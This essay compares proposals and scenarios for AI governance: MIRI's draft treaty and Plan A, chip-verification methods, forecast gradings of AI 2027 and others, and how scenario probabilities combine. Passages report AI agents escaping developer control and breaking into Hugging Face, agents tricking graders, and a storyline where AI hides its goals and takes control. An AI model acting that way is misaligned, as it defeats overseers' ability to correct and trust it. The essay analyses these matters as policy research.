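Two American groups have worked out in detail what governments could agree to. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published "Plan A", a scenario that its announcement, *AI 2040*, describes as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

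| | Plan A | MIRI's draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About a decade of slower progress, or longer if alignment remains unsolved | As long as necessary, possibly decades |
| Training | Pauses during negotiations, then resumes | No runs above 10²⁴ FLOP; approval and monitoring above 10²² |
| Research | Companies publish almost everything | States ban research that leads towards superintelligence |
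| Chips | Computing power keeps growing under national caps | Groups of more than 16 H100-class chips only in monitored sites |
| Regulation | Each country regulates its own companies, and all can check | A US–China council leads, with a technical body |

(The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.)

GPT-4 used about 20 times as much compute as MIRI's proposed treaty would allow for a new model. People could keep using existing models, and the treaty makes exceptions for specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues chose a strict limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous.

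The designs differ most on research. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo argues that openness improves safety research, exposes dangerous practices and lets other companies and countries catch up, so that no one has a monopoly. But if the deal collapsed, a new race would be even faster, because everyone would know more about building powerful AI and computing power would have grown ten- or a hundredfold. Plan A therefore calls for destroying the data centres built since the deal if it breaks down. Nobody could destroy the published research in the same way, which seems a weakness in the plan.

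MIRI's treaty avoids that problem but has to last much longer. *Executive summary*, a summary of Plan A, argues against a complete and permanent pause because it would probably collapse within years or decades, perhaps when relations between the great powers were worse, and because a longer pause gives a secret project more time to succeed. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might one day have to choose between the risk that somebody is cheating and the risk of building superintelligence themselves.

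Neither group expects an agreement soon. Scher and colleagues think the political will doesn't exist yet, so they propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. Plan A estimates a 5% to 20% chance that it, or something like it, will happen. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it does. These figures imply only a 4% to 17% chance that the world adopts such a plan and avoids catastrophe.

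One reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement finds the politics unconvincing for another reason. The reader argues that if American leaders believed superintelligence was near and dangerous, they would take over the AI companies. The US could still make a deal with China, but the government would then have to keep to the limits itself instead of imposing them on private companies.

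### What inspectors could check

Verification means checking that another party to an agreement is keeping it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume that a well-resourced government is trying to cheat. They recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, because few factories make advanced chips, while a model could be trained across many small data centres.

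| Method | What it could show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Declared chips stay where they are | Governments must let inspectors in |
| Chips report their own location | Roughly where each chip is | A cheat who extracts a chip's secret key can fake its location |
| Data centres keep registries of chip use, and inspectors rerun some of the work | Too few chip-hours remain for a banned training run | Both sides must trust the computers that rerun the work |
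| Inspectors measure power use | Whether chips are probably training a model | A cheat can disguise training as other work |
| Engineers limit connections between groups of chips | Groups can answer users but can't efficiently train together | Inspectors need continued access |
| A secure processor monitors each chip | Whether the chip is doing its declared work | It needs development and must resist tampering |

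Location reports rely on the speed of light. A chip that answers a trusted server within one millisecond can't be more than 150 kilometres away, since the signal must travel there and back. Limits on connections rely on the fact that chips training a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, while chips answering users send out little more than text. In one example from Scher and Thiergart, 128 chips can communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside.

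Inspectors could start counting chips immediately. Most other methods need years of development. However, Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one kind of secure processor in under two years and then add it to existing chips. Interviews and whistleblower programmes could also reveal activities that leave little trace in hardware.

Checking compliance would be cheap compared with building data centres. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the initial hardware for Plan A would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. About 99% of AI computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare. But if the world had the equivalent of 10 million H100-class chips, the other 1% would equal 100,000 of them. Whether that matters depends on how many chips a forbidden training run needs.

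### Why a fixed limit wears out

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, and a country wants to complete one secretly in 90 days. An H100 can do about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At 40% utilisation, it does about 3.1 × 10²¹ in 90 days, so the run needs about 325,000 chips. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, the site would be hard to hide because it would use about 455 megawatts, as much as a medium-sized power station produces.

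Better algorithms make cheating easier every year. The table assumes that the compute needed for a given result keeps halving every eight months.

| Years after the treaty | Compute for the same result | Chips for a 90-day run | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁷ FLOP | 325,000 | 455 MW |
| 1 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 115,000 | 161 MW |
| 2 | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 41,000 | 57 MW |
| 3 | 4.4 × 10²⁵ | 14,000 | 20 MW |

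After three years, about 14,000 chips are enough, and the country no longer needs to cheat, because a run of 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP is far below the limit. If it still wanted to hide the run, it could use 5,000 chips for eight and a half months or spread the chips over several sites. A fixed threshold therefore stops limiting what models can do, even though it still limits the size of training runs.

The members could lower the threshold by a factor of about 2.8 every year, but inspectors would then have to watch ever smaller groups of chips. Scher and colleagues assume that efficiency improves threefold a year and warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, so they want to restrict research as well. Under their treaty, 16 unmonitored H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% utilisation. After three years of progress in algorithms, the same chips could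 get an equally good result in about ten weeks.

Progress might slow under a treaty, since researchers couldn't test ideas in the largest models. It might also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of average progress. A treaty could instead limit capability, as in "Licensed Utopia", but inspectors would then need reliable tests of what a model can do. Scher and Thiergart say the science of such tests is still in its early stages.

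### The case against limits

The most common objection is that if America slowed down, China would overtake it. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because it could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese companies depend on American progress, because they learn from American models and copy proven methods. It estimates that they are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. If American companies released each model six months later, Chinese companies would have to wait longer to learn from it.

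If the United States used less computing power, its lead over China would shrink but perhaps not disappear. ChinaTalk cites an estimate that America's top laboratories have 16 times as much AI computing power as China's, and that this alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds just over three months, and an American company that gave up half its computing power would lose only about three months of its lead.

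These estimates are uncertain, and they support only a short slowdown. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead. His proposal is for the United States to pause AI research first, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

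Delaying AI could also delay medical cures. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Kokotajlo replies, in the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, that today's AI would transform society about as much as the internet did even if it never improved again. Under Plan A, the economy still grows extremely fast, and only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37. But some cures may need better AI, and they would come too late for patients who die in the meantime. How much delay is acceptable depends largely on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues consider a 10% risk of extinction intolerable, but someone who puts the risk at one in a million would see little reason to wait.

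Critics also fear that governments would abuse the power to track chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues accept that an authoritarian government could do so, but they think superintelligence without a treaty would be worse, because perhaps one to ten people would control it. This reply is persuasive if superintelligence is near. If it is decades away, governments would gain surveillance powers long before there was a comparable danger to prevent.

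Others think it is too early to decide whether to slow AI development. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, aren't sure that the benefits of slowing down outweigh the costs, especially if governments regulate badly. They would first specify when automated research becomes dangerous, and push companies towards safer work only if AI reached that point. Scher and colleagues answer that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and that once a dangerous model exists, inspectors must control its use as well as the training of new ones. Fist and colleagues nevertheless want governments to develop verification technology and prepare for diplomacy now. If governments wait for a crisis before funding that work, they will have little more than inspectors and cameras to verify any agreement they negotiate.

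## How well have the scenarios matched events so far?

In the Diplomacy scenario, an AI agent escapes from its developer in the autumn of 2027, and within months governments agree to pool money for safety research. Real agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, more than a year before the escape in the scenario, but no agreement between states followed. Although Özcan and colleagues weren't predicting either event, their stories include dates that can be compared with the record.

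Events that resemble a scenario can still differ from it in their causes or effects. In Take-off, the leading company keeps its best model to itself in 2027, mainly because serving customers uses too much computing power. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the general public earlier than that, in April 2026, but did so because the model was too good at hacking. In Plateau, AI agents trick their graders and progress stalls. Real agents do try to trick their graders, but progress hasn't stalled.

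Some parts of a scenario can't be checked. The plateau scenario describes how Europe would gain ground if American investment dried up. That hasn't happened, so nobody knows whether the reasoning is right.

### The authors' grades for *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project wanted *AI 2027* to be accurate. In February 2026, it published *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, in which Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, two of the scenario's authors, graded the 2025 part of the story. They estimated how fast the real world had moved on 15 numerical predictions. Overall, they put progress at about 65% of the pace in the story.

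| Measure | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5%, then 81% by the end of the year |
| 80% time horizon for coding | Two versions of the curve | 66% or 104% of the predicted pace |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
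| Speed-up of AI software research | Rising through 2025 | Behind schedule |
| Computing power | Rapid growth | Mostly on schedule, but probably no training run much larger than GPT-4.5's |

Models started at 72% on SWE-bench Verified and had made only a fifth of the predicted gain by mid-2025. OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion in April and took about six months to reach $500 billion, rather than the predicted two. The research speed-up looks slow mainly because the authors now think AI was helping less in early 2025 than they had assumed.

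The grade for time horizons depends on which prediction one uses. Progress was at 66% of the pace on the April 2025 graph, which contained an error, but at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the model behind the graph. The lower figure seems fairer because the graph is the prediction readers saw.

The score also depends on how the predictions are weighted. A simple average of all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%, but seven of the 15 concern computing power. If those seven had averaged 100%, the other eight would have averaged only 53%. Lifland and Kokotajlo therefore averaged the predictions within each category first, which gives 58% to 66%. They are more confident about how much computing power companies will have than about how capable a given amount of it will make AI. Their choice lowered their score, which makes the grading more credible.

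In the story, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the story's pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The authors expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, so they changed the estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

They judged most of the story's descriptions to be on schedule. Coding agents took off in 2025, for example, while personal assistants that order food had trouble attracting users. But some descriptions were easy to get right, such as the account of how companies train a model to follow written rules, which was already true when the story came out. The story clearly overstated the leading company's advantage. The fictional OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, whereas the authors put the real lead among American companies at two months or less.

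By August 2026, the AI Futures Project had raised its estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%. The increase may be partly due to a change in which predictions were graded. The new grading left out the benchmark scores for mid-2025, which had been among the worst misses, and the predictions about computing power for late 2025, which had mostly come true. The group was pleased with its section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", but not with the one on the middle of the year, "China Wakes Up". In the story, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects, which had not happened.

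One prediction for the end of 2026 is that the leading company will be worth $2.5 trillion. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, when its shares had risen 17%. Fortune reported on 4 December that they were about 45% above the offer price, which implies a value of about $2.2 trillion. Another prediction for the end of 2026 is that AI will make software research 1.9 times as fast. This is close to METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has doubled, if the two measure the same thing.

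The third prediction, an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks, looks much too high. METR's figure for Mythos Preview in the spring was four hours, and it would have to double almost five times by the end of the year to reach 120 hours. AI falls even further short on the real research tasks that Naam analysed.

### The authors' changing dates

The forecasts behind *AI 2027* have moved in both directions. According to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), by January 2026 Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can take over coding had slipped to late 2029, and Lifland's to early 2032. Kokotajlo attributed the change to better models of the question and slightly slower progress than expected. Marcus had already argued in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* (November 2025) that the delay proved American policy had rested on a fantasy.

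Five months later, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave earlier dates for an "automated coder", defined as AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount.

The forecast moved 18 months earlier for two main reasons. Time horizons were growing faster, so Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to four. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 and lowered the 80% time horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one. That removes about 1.6 doublings, or just over six months at the new rate. A third of the shift therefore came from a judgement about what the milestone requires, and the rest mostly from the faster trend.

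In August, the project added two other ways to forecast the same milestone, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave nearly the same answer, which Kokotajlo found striking. But he had estimated the inputs for all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if different people had estimated them.

The project brought its dates forward again in November, after METR's latest report. It estimates that AI able to fully automate AI research will more likely than not arrive in 2027, while Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance somewhat below 50%. But Zvi agrees with forecasters bringing their dates forward, and thinks many should have done so months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were progressing internally.

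Forecasters moved these dates by a year and a half in response to a few months of data. Marcus was right that the date had slipped, but he was wrong to treat the change as final. Good forecasters should change their minds when they get new evidence, but a reader who bases a plan on any one of these dates will probably have to revise it soon.

### What other graders found

Other people have graded *AI 2027*, and their results depend heavily on how they count. *AI 2027 tracker* (2026) lists 53 predictions. After one year, its author considered 14 confirmed, three ahead of schedule, ten on track and four behind. Another 13 were "emerging", and nine could not be tested yet. The predictions that were confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track make up 51% of the list, but 87% of the 31 with a clear verdict. Confirmed predictions alone make up 26% of the list.

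An earlier check, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), found in September 2025 that events were about one month behind the story and that every prediction for August had essentially come true. A reader pointed out that the story was then less than six months old, so a one-month delay meant progress was 20% to 25% slower than predicted. Even that estimate understated the slowdown, because the best model's score on SWE-bench Verified was still four points below the prediction for mid-2025 at the end of December.

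FutureSearch, a forecasting company, reviewed *AI 2027* in April 2026. Its forecasters had worked on the story's original timelines, so it isn't a complete outsider, but they had been the most cautious of the group. The review is most convincing on hacking, where the story predicted the cause as well as the event. In the story, OpenBrain's model becomes a good hacker because the company trains it to write code and browse the web. Anthropic gave almost the same explanation for Mythos Preview's hacking skills, which came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

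FutureSearch's political parallels are looser. In May 2027 in the story, OpenBrain sidelines or fires employees who sympathise with AI safety. FutureSearch compares this to the Pentagon's decision in early 2026 to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, but the two events have different actors, targets and dates. Anyone who already knows what happened can find a passage in a long story that resembles it. The reviewer concedes that the story's accuracy is hard to measure. The reviewer also still thinks superhuman coders are unlikely to arrive by March 2027, but moved the forecast for their arrival from 2032 to 2031.

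Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* provides another test. In June 2024, Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted AGI by 2027, computing clusters costing a trillion dollars and a race between the United States and China. A scorecard published two years later grades eight of the main predictions:

| Prediction | Grade in mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| Models outperform college graduates at knowledge work by 2025 or 2026 | On track |
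| Computing power and algorithms each improve about threefold a year | On track |
| Investment grows towards a trillion dollars | On track, and faster than predicted |
| Open models fade, and secret algorithms protect America's lead | Wrong |
| AI can do the work of an AI researcher by 2027 | Open |
| The US government starts its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | Open |
| An intelligence explosion begins between 2027 and 2029 | Too early |
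| Superintelligence brings a decisive advantage in the 2030s | Too early |

The one wrong prediction matters a great deal to the essay's argument. Aschenbrenner wanted American companies to guard their models and algorithms like state secrets. If China can publish a model of similar strength a few months later, better security delays rivals but doesn't stop them from getting the technology. One reader objected to the grade because the best models are still closed and investors are still paying for them. The grader replied that the essay's advice depends on the wider claim that the lead would last, and promised to reconsider if open models fell more than 18 months behind for two generations in a row. Few other graders have said in advance what would change their minds.

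Claude helped considerably with this scorecard and did most of the analysis for *How did Leo do* (2026), an earlier evaluation of the essay. Using an AI system makes it easier to check dozens of claims, but the two evaluations may share mistakes because both relied on Claude.

The AI Futures Project lists previous forecasting successes among its sources for *AI 2027*, the best known being Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*, from August 2021. More than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo anticipated models that reason step by step, training runs costing $100 million and sweeping American controls on chip exports. He dated some other advances too late. In the story, AI matches expert players of the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's Cicero was already playing at a high level in 2022. The record is impressive for a story covering five years, but it is also subject to selection, since people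 remember a scenario from 2021 largely because it did well and have forgotten most of the others.

The lists also contain fewer independent tests than predictions. One strong new model can raise benchmark scores, time horizons, revenue and valuations at once, so four correct predictions may reflect a single success. None of these gradings has tested the most important part of *AI 2027*, in which AI takes over its own development and hides its goals.

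### The Centre's five stories against 2026

The Centre for Future Generations published its stories in July 2025, so most of their dates are still in the future. The table compares ten statements with the record up to early December 2026.

| Scenario | Statement | Date in the story | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Progress stalls, and money for larger models dries up | Late 2026 | Not met |
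| Take-off | New agents bring a leap in software engineering | February 2026 | Met |
| Take-off | A Chinese open-weight developer trails only the top three American companies | Mid-2026 | Met |
| Take-off | The leading company withholds its best model from the public | 2027 | Early (April 2026) |
| Arms Race | AI finds unknown flaws in widely used software | Mid-2026 | Early (April 2026) |
| Arms Race | Chinese companies stop publishing model weights | Second half of 2026 | Not met |
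| Diplomacy | Britain and Canada host the first AI Security Summit | September 2026 | Not met, as far as is known |
| Diplomacy | An agent breaks out of its developer's control | Autumn 2027 | Early (July 2026) |
| Big AI | A shortage of chips leaves Chinese developers far behind | 2026 to mid-2027 | Not met so far |
| Big AI | Fewer students enrol in computer science | By 2028 | Early (autumn 2026) |

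The statement about February 2026 is precise. Claude Opus 4.6 came out that month, and Kokotajlo and colleagues reported in April that coding agents had "exploded in usefulness and popularity". Claude Code alone was earning more than $2.5 billion a year. According to FutureSearch, Mythos Preview found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in April, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years.

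The statements that came true or came early are mostly about what AI can do, while the failures are mostly about how investors and governments respond. *AI 2027* was likewise more accurate about coding than about Chinese policy, and Aschenbrenner was more accurate about computing power than about who would share the technology. The sample is small, but the pattern makes sense because technical trends often continue for several years, whereas a political decision may depend on a few people.

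In the story of the Diplomacy summit, the UK AI Security Institute coordinates international work on safety and persuades the prime minister to act. Zvi reports in *AI #188* that the White House was cutting off the institute in the autumn of 2026. American technology leaders did sign a "morally binding" White House accord on AI safety, and the United States and China held a summit. So governments and companies were discussing safety, but not through the institute that coordinates the work in the story.

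Some correct predictions don't help to tell the scenarios apart, because several scenarios share them. Undergraduate enrolment in American computer and information science programmes fell by more than 12% in the autumn of 2026, and by 18% over two years, according to National Student Clearinghouse data reported by Business Standard. This fits Big AI, but universities also have to rethink computer science degrees in Arms Race and Take-off. Coding agents become routine by mid-2026 even in Plateau. The investment drought has not arrived, which is more informative because only Plateau depends on it.

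### Why Britain replaced its first set

The Government Office for Science warned in its first report that parts of the scenarios might soon become dated. It replaced the scenarios within three years of writing them and less than 14 months after publishing them.

The Government Office for Science gives three reasons for redoing its scenarios. AI had changed from chatbots that answer questions into agents that work through long tasks. Investment and use had grown enormously, with capital spending by the largest technology companies more than doubling between 2023 and 2025. Politics had also shifted, as DeepSeek's January 2025 model ended America's uncontested lead and the US government turned from safety towards growth. The office kept most of its original uncertainties but rewrote all the evidence and stories.

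| 2023 set | 2026 set | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | Models are easier to get, but adoption falls from 2 to 1 |
| AI "Wild West" | Open Frontier | Capability falls from 3 to 1, with more attention to the benefits of open models |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Adoption rises from 3 to 5 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Take-Off | Safety falls from 4 to 1, and global cooperation from 2 to 1 |
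| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Merged into Take-Off | Both stories had covered misaligned AI |
| None | Augmented Growth | New, to balance risks and opportunities |

The scores run from 1 to 5, but a given score means different things in the two sets, because even a 1 for capability now means systems better than those of mid-2026. A fall from 3 to 1 therefore means that progress slows from now on. AI in Open Frontier could still be more capable than in the "Wild West" scenario it replaced.

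The most telling change is to the AI Disappoints scenario. In the old version, AI has improved only somewhat since the early 2020s, and investors are looking for the next big thing. The office now thinks AI is "unlikely to conclusively disappoint", even if progress slows. Within three years, events had overtaken the lowest scenario in a range meant to last seven. The office also raised the adoption score in Transformation Economy. It could have found that mistake without waiting for events, because AI can't displace workers across the economy if only a moderate number of firms use it.

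To make the new scenarios last longer, the office focused on what AI will be able to do by 2030 and how that will affect people, and avoided tracking individual models. This should help, but it also leaves far fewer dated statements to check before 2030.

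## Are the scenarios true alternatives, and can they be given probabilities?

The Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios overlap, as did two that the Government Office for Science merged when it rewrote its own. The five overlap because their names describe different things. Plateau and Take-off describe how fast AI improves, Big AI describes who controls it, and Arms Race and Diplomacy describe how states behave. Every future involves all three, so several of the scenarios can come true together or one after another. That makes it hard to say how likely each one is.

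### Which scenarios can happen together?

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarises the AI 2027 story as an intelligence explosion during a US–China arms race, in which the US government turns the AI companies into something like defence contractors. The story therefore combines the take-off, arms race and consolidation scenarios.

Other scenarios can follow each other. The Centre for Future Generations notes that "Unstable Pause", an ending of Diplomacy, may come to resemble Arms Race or Take-off once companies start scaling up again. It also assumes that the automation of research progresses equally in Arms Race and Diplomacy until 2027, so test scores from 2026 could not be used to tell the two apart. Hobbs and colleagues mention another sequence, in which AI advances rapidly until 2027 and then plateaus.

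| Pair | Both at once? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau and Take-off | No, only in turn | A breakthrough can end a plateau, and a take-off can run out of chips |
| Plateau and Big AI | Yes | In Slow Burn, many start-ups collapse in 2028 but large technology companies survive |
| Plateau and Arms Race | Yes | States can race for drones and cyberweapons, though the Centre rules this out |
| Plateau and Diplomacy | Yes | A limit is easier to enforce when progress is slow, but leaders have less reason to want one |
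| Take-off and Big AI | Yes | The first company to automate its research could leave its rivals behind |
| Take-off and Arms Race | Yes | Both happen in *AI 2027* |
| Take-off and Diplomacy | Mostly in turn | A strict limit prevents a take-off for as long as it lasts |
| Big AI and Arms Race | Yes | Governments can build their projects around a few companies |
| Big AI and Diplomacy | Yes | In "Licensed Utopia", a treaty leaves a few licensed companies very powerful |
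| Arms Race and Diplomacy | Partly | States can limit one kind of weapon and race to build others |

An arms race and diplomacy can happen at the same time. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreement limiting nuclear missiles in 1972 and kept developing new ones. Of the 210 combinations that the Centre's rules allow, 48 include both an escalating US–China rivalry and a multilateral agreement on AI.

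### Lining up the three sets

The Centre, the Government Office for Science and the OECD all describe the pace of progress, so it is the easiest basis for comparison.

| Progress to 2030 | OECD | Government Office for Science | Centre for Future Generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | Progress stalls | None | Plateau ("A bright winter") |
| Slows down | Progress slows | Slow Burn, Open Frontier | Plateau ("Decentralised mayhem") |
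| Continues | Progress continues | Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy | Big AI |
| Speeds up | Progress accelerates | Take-Off | Take-off, Arms Race |
| Speeds up until states step in | None | None | Diplomacy |

Scenarios in the same row match only roughly, and their politics can be very different. Big AI has much in common with Transformation Economy, where two American companies lead, but little with Augmented Growth, where countries agree on safety standards. The OECD's "progress accelerates" requires none of the conditions in the Government Office for Science's Take-Off, where the United States controls the best systems, China is close behind, both neglect safety, and the AI has hidden goals.

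The British Take-Off is therefore a narrower scenario than the OECD's fastest trajectory. Nearly any future that fits the British description also fits the OECD's, but many futures fit only the OECD's. The British scenario must then be less likely, however fast one expects AI to progress.

### Futures the five leave out

The most obvious omission is steady progress without a take-off or a handful of dominant companies. The Centre describes steady, moderate progress in Big AI, but that scenario always includes concentrated power. Hobbs and colleagues asked experts what AI would be able to do in 2030, and the answers fitted "progress slows" and "progress continues", though the experts also considered a wide range of other outcomes plausible. The interviews predate the advances of 2026, but they suggest that the Centre gave little space to outcomes that many specialists then expected.

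Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote two further scenarios for the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that studies emerging technologies. In the Tool AI pathway, developers build powerful systems with little ability to act on their own, and people still get many of the benefits they hoped for from AGI. Nearly every expert interviewed for the project preferred this future, at least in the near term. Most seemed to see it as a temporary way to gain time before AGI. But their preference is weak evidence of what will happen. Agents were already earning AI companies billions of dollars in 2026, so companies would now have to give up a successful product to follow this pathway.

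The other pathway, d/acc, stands for decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration. In it, communities and small organisations develop technologies that make society harder to attack or disrupt, such as local solar and battery systems that keep working when the main grid fails. A reader of the announcement objected that storing several days of electricity in batteries is still far too expensive. But the basic idea fills a gap in the Centre's set, which deliberately left out futures with powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse. A decentralised world with good defences would be one such future.

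Middle powers also deserve a larger role in the scenarios. In the Centre's stories, Europe sometimes builds its own AI or sends inspectors, but most other countries react to what the United States and China do. Open Frontier gives them a larger role. By 2030, American, European and Chinese companies all compete, and middle powers depend less on the United States, although Chinese systems have become the standard in most regions. A group of middle powers could also buy computing power together or set common conditions for access to their markets, but none of the three sets of scenarios makes such a group the main actor.

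In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a July 2026 essay on Windows on Theory, Boaz Barak starts from bad outcomes and considers what could cause them. Barak, who co-wrote *Five Worlds of AI* and works at OpenAI, covers catastrophic misuse, loss of control, a few people seizing power, and a shift in the global balance towards authoritarian states. The Centre's stories include most of these but focus less on a democratic government using AI against its own citizens. Barak points out that AI officials, unlike human ones, would not leak, blow the whistle or resign if a government told them to pursue its opponents.

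Barak thinks that if the arrival of AGI goes badly, the most likely reason is a "hot mess" with no single cause. In one example, job losses turn the public against AI, companies build fewer data centres, and scarce computing power goes to the richest customers. After a terrorist attack that used AI, the US government stops the public release of new models but keeps using them for research and defence. China begins a secret programme, and eventually one side is tempted to strike first. The example combines a slowdown, concentrated access and an arms race. None of these would be a disaster alone, and the danger comes from their combination, so the example doesn't fit into just one of the Centre's scenarios.

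### Why the scenarios can't share out 100%

The five scenarios aren't true alternatives, because some possible worlds fit two or three of them and others fit none. A forecaster therefore can't divide 100% probability among them. That would work for the Centre's original 512 combinations of yes-or-no answers, because every possible world fits exactly one.

Suppose somebody gives a take-off a 30% chance and an arms race a 40% chance. The numbers in this table are invented.

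| | Arms race | No arms race | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-off | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| No take-off | 20% | 50% | 70% |
| Total | 40% | 60% | 100% |

Adding 30% and 40% would count the 20% in the top left corner twice, so the chance of at least one of the two scenarios is 50%, not 70%. The four inner cells add up to 100%, but a table for all five scenarios would need 32 cells, and few people have a considered opinion on that many combinations.

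Conditional questions, about how likely one thing is if another happens, are easier to handle. In the table, the chance of an arms race is 20 ÷ 30, or 67%, if there is a take-off, and 20 ÷ 70, or 29%, if there isn't. These two probabilities don't have to add up to 100%, and readers can use them even if they disagree about the chance of a take-off.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, asks such questions in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In May and June 2026, it asked what would happen if AI in 2030 were only a capable assistant, and what would happen if it matched or surpassed the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers.

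| Outcome | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

(A catastrophe here kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years.)

If AI progress is rapid, the experts also see a roughly 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democratic economies will become authoritarian by 2040. Rapid progress changes forecasts of economic growth much less than forecasts of catastrophe. In a survey of economists, AI company staff and others by Tetlock and several co-authors (2026), the median respondent in every group expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year, and by around 4% if AI progress was rapid.

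These answers don't show that slowing AI down would cut the risk of catastrophe to a fifth. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* explains that a conditional forecast can differ from a causal one. For example, hostility between the great powers might lead governments to spend heavily on AI and neglect safety. Worlds with rapid progress would then be more dangerous partly because of this hostility, which slower progress would not remove.

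Forecasts can also be conditional on a test result. For METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters (people with an excellent forecasting record) estimated how likely AI research was to accelerate rapidly, given various hypothetical results. The pilot had so few participants that it was more useful for finding where they disagreed than for producing reliable probabilities. AI systems could cheaply make many more such forecasts. They now match top human forecasters on ordinary questions, but about a year ago they did significantly worse on conditional ones.

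### The cost of detail

A long story is less likely than any one of its parts. The race ending of *AI 2027* depends on roughly these eight steps:

1. AI learns to do most of the programming at a leading company.
2. This greatly speeds up AI research.
3. Training gives the AI goals its developers didn't intend.
4. The AI hides those goals.
5. China steals a leading American model.
6. The theft keeps China close behind.
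7. A committee sees warning signs but votes to continue.
8. The AI's successors take control.

If each step has an 80% chance given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all eight is 0.8⁸, or 17%.

It matters that each step's probability is estimated given that the earlier ones have happened, because the steps tend to happen together. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a fast world, in which all eight steps are certain, and a 50% chance of a slow one, in which each step independently has a 60% chance. Each step then has an overall chance of 80%, and the chance of all eight is 51%. Multiplying the overall chances would give 17%, which is far too low.

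The full story is also less likely than its ending, so critics who show that a storyline is improbable have not shown that its outcome is improbable. AI could take control without a theft or a vote. If there were a 10% chance of that whenever the story did not happen as written, the total chance of AI taking control would be 17% plus a tenth of the remaining 83%, or about 25%.

People often judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone, an error the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the conjunction fallacy. In a 1983 paper, they described an experiment with professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended. The second group's average estimate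 was more than three times as high, although relations would be suspended in every case where both events happened.

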